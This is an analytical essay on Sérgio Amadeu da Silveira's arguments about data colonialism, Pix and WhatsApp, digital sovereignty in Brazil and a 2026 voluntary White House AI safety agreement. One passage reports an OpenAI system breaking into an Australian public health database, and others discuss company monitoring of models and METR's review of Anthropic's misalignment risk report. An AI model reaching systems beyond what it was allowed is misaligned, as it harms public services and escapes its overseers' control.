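IBM's documentation supports his point about deletion. A customer could erase a user's messages, but this did not delete examples that staff had already taken from conversations and added to the chatbot's training material. The system could therefore keep what it had learned from a conversation after the messages were erased.

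His claim that the government then depended on IBM is less convincing. In 2023, Serpro described a chatbot platform with four interchangeable engines, including IBM's Watson, OpenAI's GPT and RiveScript, which follows rules that a programmer writes. In a presentation of the platform, Serpro also lists logs of all conversations as a feature, and Brazil could use such logs to train a replacement for Watson. Leaving IBM therefore looks feasible, although moving to GPT would only replace one US supplier with another.

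### From data colonialism to digital colonialism

SouGov is a small case of what Silveira calls data colonialism. He took the term from the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who argue that companies now appropriate human life by converting it into data, as colonial powers once appropriated land, resources and labour. They say this happens to people everywhere.

Silveira objects that the consequences of data collection are not the same everywhere, even though Facebook collects data in much the same way in Germany and in Brazil. A few corporations store the data and use them to train models, then sell the models back to countries that cannot build their own. Local programmers lose the work and the chance to learn from it. He adds that a theory of colonialism should also identify the coloniser.

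Silveira fills the gap with ideas from three other writers. One of them, Michael Kwet, who has studied US technology companies in South Africa, defines digital colonialism as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory. Silveira considers this concept broader than data colonialism because it includes operating systems, cloud services and other infrastructure. It would still apply if Brazil kept all its data in the country but processed it on Amazon's machines.

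Dal Yong Jin, a Korean scholar at Simon Fraser University in Canada, uses the term "platform imperialism" to include states and capital in the analysis. He argues that platforms and intellectual property move wealth to a few countries, above all the United States, and make those countries stronger. Silveira finds the idea useful but says China is its major omission.

Silveira draws on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano to explain why people in poorer countries go along with this. Quijano distinguished colonialism, the political rule that ended with independence, from coloniality, the habits of thought that survived it. Silveira sees coloniality in officials who buy the best and cheapest technology without asking who makes it. He says nothing is more reasonable than this practice, or more destructive of local invention.

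His example is the São Paulo state court, which agreed to pay Microsoft more than a billion reais for an AI system and, he says, never considered giving the work to Brazilian universities and companies. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, blocked the contract. Its officials were Brazilian too, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on coloniality as an explanation.

Silveira's most sweeping claim is that data always flow from South to North, and never from the United States or Europe to Brazil or Argentina. Chinese companies make this hard to defend. When the Chinese company Didi bought 99, it gained control of data about millions of Brazilian passengers. Silveira himself mentions the purchase as a reason to include China in platform imperialism. He could answer that China counts as part of the North in this field, but then "North" would mean only the places where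 the big platforms are, and his claim would be true by definition.

TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, spent years collecting data on Americans and Europeans, and Mercado Livre collects data on Brazilians for an Argentine company. Silveira also quotes a French government report, led by the mathematician Cédric Villani, that calls France and Europe "cybercolonies" in many respects. This implies that data also flows from one part of the North to another. Silveira replies that Europe is still far better placed than South America or Africa, which is true but makes the difference one of degree.

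A more defensible claim would be that data flow towards the companies with the most capital and computing power, few of which are in Latin America or Africa. This would preserve most of his argument about inequality. Silveira himself is less certain than the one-way claim implies. He ends the essay by saying it is still controversial whether any of these concepts fits the facts.

### Pix and WhatsApp

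In one famous case in Brazil, WhatsApp failed to extend its dominance to payments. Pix, the Central Bank's public system for instant payments, is free for individuals. Silveira told the Institute of Network Cultures that he had always wondered why bankers accepted it, since they earned fees on the transfers it replaced. He offers the hypothesis that they preferred Pix to WhatsApp, which already reached nearly every small business in the country and was about to launch its own payments. He says the idea for Pix came from the Central Bank.

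The dates give him only limited support. The Central Bank published the basic requirements for an instant payment system in December 2018, announced in August 2019 that it would run the system itself, and introduced the name Pix in February 2020. WhatsApp launched payments in Brazil on 15 June 2020. Eight days later the Central Bank suspended the service, saying it needed to assess the risks to competition and data privacy. Pix opened to all users on 16 November 2020, and WhatsApp's transfers resumed in May 2021.

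WhatsApp's launch therefore came too late to explain the design of Pix. Bankers may have expected it, because WhatsApp had been testing payments in India since 2018, but that would be evidence of a motive, not of what they decided. They also had less choice than the hypothesis assumes, because rules from February 2020 required institutions with more than 500,000 customer accounts to join Pix. Not all bankers treated WhatsApp as an enemy, either, since Banco do Brasil and Nubank were partners in its launch.

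The suspension is better evidence of a contest between WhatsApp and Pix than anything the bankers did, because a regulator imposed it and it kept WhatsApp out of payments while Brazilians were signing up for Pix.

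## Why does he think AI companies cannot be left to govern themselves?

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House. Silveira told Brazil's public news agency that Trump had "completely and irresponsibly" handed democratic control of AI to the corporations that develop it, as León reports in *Autorregulação da IA de Trump é carta branca a big tech* (2026).

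Silveira wants elected governments to regulate AI. He also believes a state can stay sovereign only if it has its own technology, so he mostly proposes building public infrastructure.

### What the companies promised

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the agreement. Duball gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised to monitor their models to keep them from breaking into computer systems, and to train internal teams for this work, León writes in *Trump anuncia autorregulação da IA por bigtechs em meio a temor social* (2026). Each company will also hire an independent auditor to check its controls and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

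Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The signatories accepted that "over time" it might make sense to turn the steps into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which is close to Silveira's reading.

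### His objections

Silveira said the internal controls the companies promised add nothing important, because they already monitor their models. But a week earlier, an OpenAI system had broken into a database of Australia's public health service, which OpenAI called unintentional. Whatever monitoring OpenAI had did not prevent the break-in. Silveira may be right that the companies promised little new, but better monitoring would still be worth having.

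METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's own risk report in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a greater danger.

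Silveira also asked how far an auditor paid by the company would go in making criticisms that upset its shareholders. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work under laws that set out what they must check, and they risk lawsuits or the loss of their licence if they hide a problem. A voluntary agreement carries no such penalties, and an AI company could replace an auditor it found too strict. Outside reviewers can be blunt, as METR was, but the public can't count on every company to invite them.

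Even excellent monitoring and auditing would leave the decisions with the companies. The White House agreement gives nobody outside an AI company the power to stop a project, so if an auditor reports a serious danger, the company's own board decides what to do about it. By contrast, Brazil's Central Bank could suspend WhatsApp's payments in 2020 because it had legal power over payment systems.

Some industry leaders want stricter rules than Trump does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the agreement, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would get rules that suit them. Silveira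 distrusts the same companies and might well share Sacks's suspicion, but he would want the state to write tougher rules without them rather than drop the rules.

Silveira's distrust comes partly from how Big Tech companies have fought regulation in Brazil's Congress. In *Índice de soberania digital* (2025), he and Jeff Xiong write that the companies joined far-right deputies to stop a vote on bill 2630, which would have regulated social media platforms. He and Xiong conclude from this that Big Tech can interfere in any vote that threatens its interests. The companies also lobbied against the AI bill, number 2338, which the Senate passed in December 2024. Silveira and Xiong object that its risk reports were weaker than civil society groups had demanded and that it allowed indiscriminate facial recognition. The AI bill suggests a more limited power, since the companies got it softened but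 could not stop the Senate from passing it.

### The risks he has in mind

Silveira told León that AI threatens democracy, the environment and public health, and that it threatens privacy by making mass surveillance possible. He said most about health, where he worries about Big Tech's research partnerships with drug companies, and about people who diagnose themselves with a chatbot or take medicine without seeing a doctor.

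The research partnerships are probably less worrying than chatbots that give medical advice. A drug that a company designs with AI still has to pass clinical trials before a regulator approves it, but a chatbot can advise millions of people without a comparable test. His argument for state regulation is therefore stronger for chatbots.

*Soberania e Tecnodiversidade* (Silveira, 2025) cites an estimate that one question to ChatGPT uses as much electricity as a 10-watt lamp does in two and a half minutes. By the same estimate, 700 million questions a day would use as much electricity as 35,000 US homes and evaporate as much fresh water as 1.2 million people need to drink. Silveira calls these environmental impacts large. They seem fairly small for a service used worldwide, though the estimate leaves out the resources used to train the model. His concern is more justified in towns that house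 data centres, where a single site can strain the local supply of water and power.

He says less about the danger behind the companies' first promise, that a model may do something its makers never intended. In the 2025 article he makes light of weekly announcements that AI will take control of humanity, and writes that each system still performs only the specific tasks it was trained for. That was already out of date, because by then a single model could write programs, translate and answer medical questions. The Australian break-in is a better argument against self-regulation than several of the risks on his list, because it harmed a public service that had no say in how OpenAI tested or supervised its system.

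### An instrument of US power?

Silveira distrusts the companies partly because they are American. In the 2025 article he describes AI, data centres and cloud providers as geopolitical instruments. He quotes a 2019 order in which Trump declared continued American leadership in AI to be of "paramount importance" to economic and national security, and points to US efforts to keep advanced chips from China. The United States has 54 per cent of the world's largest data centres, against 16 per cent for China. He complains that senior Brazilian officials call technology merely a means, while the Americans also treat it as an end.

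US military and intelligence agencies do depend on these companies. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a ten-year, $600 million cloud contract, and in 2022 the Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud work worth up to $9 billion. Known military-related contracts with Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft rose about thirteenfold in value between 2008 and 2024. Their value is still small compared with the companies' revenues, though secret contracts would add to it.

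The army has also recruited technology executives as part-time reservists. It swore in the first four in June 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Detachment 201* (2025), and a second group followed a year later.

A company can refuse military work, but another can take it over. Google gave up its part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after more than 3,000 employees signed a petition against it in 2018. Amazon and Microsoft then took over, so the military still got the technology.

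In trade policy, the companies seem to influence the US government more than it directs them. In July 2025 the United States opened an investigation into Brazil's trade practices, including its electronic payment services. A report from a lobby group funded by Google, Meta, Amazon and others may have influenced the decision, according to Agência Pública's *How Trump's trade war with Brazil serves Big Tech's interests* (2025). A joint investigation by Agência Pública (2026) and news outlets in 13 countries found that by the end of 2025, the US government had put demands about digital services into agreements or commitments with at least ten countries, many of which were trying to escape Trump's tariffs.

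Silveira told the Institute of Network Cultures that Meta had asked Trump to attack Pix because Pix spoiled its plans for WhatsApp. The scope of the US investigation is consistent with this claim but doesn't show who asked for the investigation. In any case, "instrument" is too simple a word for the companies' relationship with the US government, because they also use its trade power for their own ends.

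### Sovereign clouds and the CLOUD Act

US companies sell "sovereign clouds" to reassure governments that worry about this relationship. These services keep a country's data inside its borders, and the companies promise to follow its rules. Silveira wrote in 2023 that the companies had created the product to avoid losing the European market, and that Oracle was already selling it in Brazil. He thinks the product changes little, because the company still runs the machines, controls the data and collects the revenue.

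His legal argument rests on the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets US authorities with a valid order require a US provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data are stored abroad. An American court could therefore compel a Brazilian ministry's US supplier to hand over records kept in São Paulo.

Silveira supports this by citing a French Senate hearing in June 2025. By his account, senators asked Microsoft's legal representative whether data on the company's machines in France would be subject only to French authorities, and the representative said no. Such an answer confirms the legal risk, but it doesn't show that the US government has ever used the law to obtain French data.

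In the 2025 article he goes further, saying the CLOUD Act makes it possible to block machines and systems anywhere. This overstates the law, which is about disclosing data. An order to cut off a foreign customer would need another legal basis, such as sanctions. Still, for a government that runs its hospitals or courts on a rented cloud, a cut-off might be a more serious threat than disclosure.

He also rejects the "sovereign" clouds of Brazil's state computing companies, Serpro and Dataprev, because they use technology from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The CLOUD Act's reach over these services should depend on how they work. If Serpro's staff alone run the machines and hold the encryption keys, the US supplier may have nothing readable to hand over. His wider complaint about dependence would still stand, because Brazil would need the supplier for updates and spare parts.

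### Measuring digital sovereignty

Silveira defines digital sovereignty as a society's ability to decide which technologies and data it creates and uses, and for what purpose. He compares it to food sovereignty, the idea from peasant movements that a community should choose what it plants and eats.

Brazil's software industry association, ABES, defends a rival version of digital sovereignty, which it calls competitive, in which Brazilian companies would develop local technology as part of global innovation networks. Silveira points out that Microsoft, Google and Amazon belong to ABES, and says its plan would leave Brazil supplying data and building apps for Big Tech's systems. That is a fair warning about the association's interests, but it doesn't show that a Brazilian company would do better by working apart from the systems its customers already use.

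Xiong devised an index to measure a country's digital sovereignty, and in 2025 he and Silveira applied it to Brazil. They rated 16 indicators from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the country has not treated independence in that area as a concern, 3 means it is making progress but still depends heavily on others, and 5 means it depends on others little or not at all.

| Area | Brazil's level on each indicator | Average |
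|---|---|---|
| Data | Data protection law 3; storage in the country 1; control of transfers abroad 1; data as capital and the sharing of its value 1 | 1.5 |
| Infrastructure | Basic hardware 2; basic software, including cloud platforms 1; applications 2; information security 3 | 2.0 |
| Governance | Making digital law 3; enforcing it 3; role in technical standards 2; role in international rules of conduct 2 | 2.5 |
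| Capability | Research and development 2; university training 3; industrial engineering 3; fit with national strategy 2 | 2.5 |

Brazil doesn't reach level 4 in any area. It scores lowest on data because, although it has a data protection law, it has no general rule that data must stay in the country. It scores higher on enforcement, mainly because its Supreme Court blocked X in 2024 until Musk agreed to obey its orders.

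The levels depend heavily on the authors' judgement. They give Brazil a 3 for its ability to make digital law, yet in the same passage they say Big Tech's lobbying still dominates decisions. They give it a 1 for basic software because the government abandoned its free software projects. Another researcher might reasonably have chosen a 2, since those projects left behind people who know how to do the work.

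The index is also narrower than Silveira's definition. China does well on every indicator, but the Chinese state can be independent of foreign suppliers without letting its citizens decide how it uses their data. Silveira and Xiong recommend closer cooperation with China to reduce Brazil's dependence on the United States. Yet they name China's Huawei, along with Amazon and Microsoft, as one of three foreign companies that dominate Brazil's cloud infrastructure market. A second foreign supplier would give Brazil more bargaining power, but not the independence they want.

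### What he would build

Silveira told the Institute of Network Cultures that Brazil has "no immediate alternative" to Big Tech and should build one gradually, starting with the universities. He doesn't propose to expel the companies from the Brazilian government. The state would support the work through its purchasing, as he had urged in the free software campaign. Free software would let the institutions share and adapt what they build.

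The plan goes back to a letter that about 600 researchers and activists addressed to Lula during the 2022 election campaign. They asked for a federated system to store the data of universities and research centres. In a federated system, institutions run their own data centres but connect them to share the load. The signatories also wanted the system to offer AI tools for public and private use, states, cities, universities and non-profit groups to set up data centres together, and the science ministry to have teams that look for promising technologies. In September 2023, Silveira wrote that the government had adopted none of their proposals.

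His judgement of Lula's government had not improved much by his 2026 interview. He acknowledged that it had inherited a badly damaged administration from Jair Bolsonaro, and that its technology documents were the first to mention digital sovereignty. But he saw "more discourse than concrete projects". He accused Serpro, a state computing company, of acting as a reseller for Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, although Brazil is unusual in the region for having state companies that could build alternatives. In the 2025 article, he had also written that the finance ministry planned to attract foreign data centres while the government had no plan to build public ones.

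According to Silveira, government officials ask what would happen if they took everything off Amazon tomorrow, find that they have no replacement, and renew the contract, so no one builds one. Starting with the universities is sensible because they have skilled staff and could move their email and research archives in stages. It would also be a fair test of his idea, since a ministry would have little reason to trust a group of universities with health records if they couldn't run their own email reliably.

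Renting cloud services from private Brazilian companies may reduce exposure to US law sooner than building public data centres. NeoFeed reported that the owner of Locaweb, a web-hosting company, launched a cloud service in March 2026 to compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, following an earlier Brazilian service called Magalu Cloud. Renting from these companies would not satisfy Silveira's demand for public control, so he would have to decide whether public control or reducing exposure to US law matters more.

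### Cost, quality and the danger of the state

Silveira concedes that Big Tech's clouds are cheaper, but he compares digital infrastructure to steel and oil. He says that part of Brazil's elite wanted to keep exporting ore and importing American steel, and that the country got its national steel company and Petrobras, the state oil company, only after political fights. These examples show that a state can create an industry from almost nothing. But a steelworks can stay useful for decades, while the chips in an AI data centre lose much of their value within a few years, so the state would have to keep paying to replace them.

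The cost is harder to dismiss with AI. By an estimate he cites, training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost at least $63 million, and he says training keeps getting more expensive. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable models and universities only 15. Still, the São Paulo court's blocked contract with Microsoft was worth more than a billion reais, well over $63 million. The Brazilian state evidently has money for technology, and his argument about purchasing power is strongest here.

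Silveira argues that Brazil doesn't need to copy the biggest models, in answer to some officials who told him that technology is like a pen, so one should simply use the best. He favours smaller systems for particular needs, and federated learning, in which several institutions train one model together. Each trains it on its own records and shares only the resulting adjustments to the model. Hospitals could build a diagnostic tool this way without sharing patients' files.

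He gives no results showing how well such systems would perform against commercial ones. He mentions DeepSeek, a Chinese company that greatly reduced the cost of training a large model, but notes that it still needed enormous amounts of data and many chips. He overlooks a cheaper option. DeepSeek lets others download its models, so a Brazilian university could run one on its own machines without paying to train it or sending data abroad. The university would still depend on a foreign company for the next version.

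Public infrastructure would also put more data in the hands of the state, which may abuse it. Silveira takes this danger seriously and opposes facial recognition by the police, including in Ceará and Bahia, whose governments are linked to Lula's Workers' Party. He says that if a camera misidentified him, an older white man, in his middle-class neighbourhood, probably nothing would happen to him, but the same mistake in a poor district could be fatal. He also doesn't want "enemies who might be in power" to be able to watch him.

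A federated system would help a little, because no single office would hold everything. But a future president could still order public universities and state companies to hand over their records, perhaps more easily than he could order Microsoft to. Silveira's demand that society decide which data anyone may create would offer better protection, because a government cannot misuse a face scan that was never taken. But he does not explain who would enforce these limits against the state that owned the machines.
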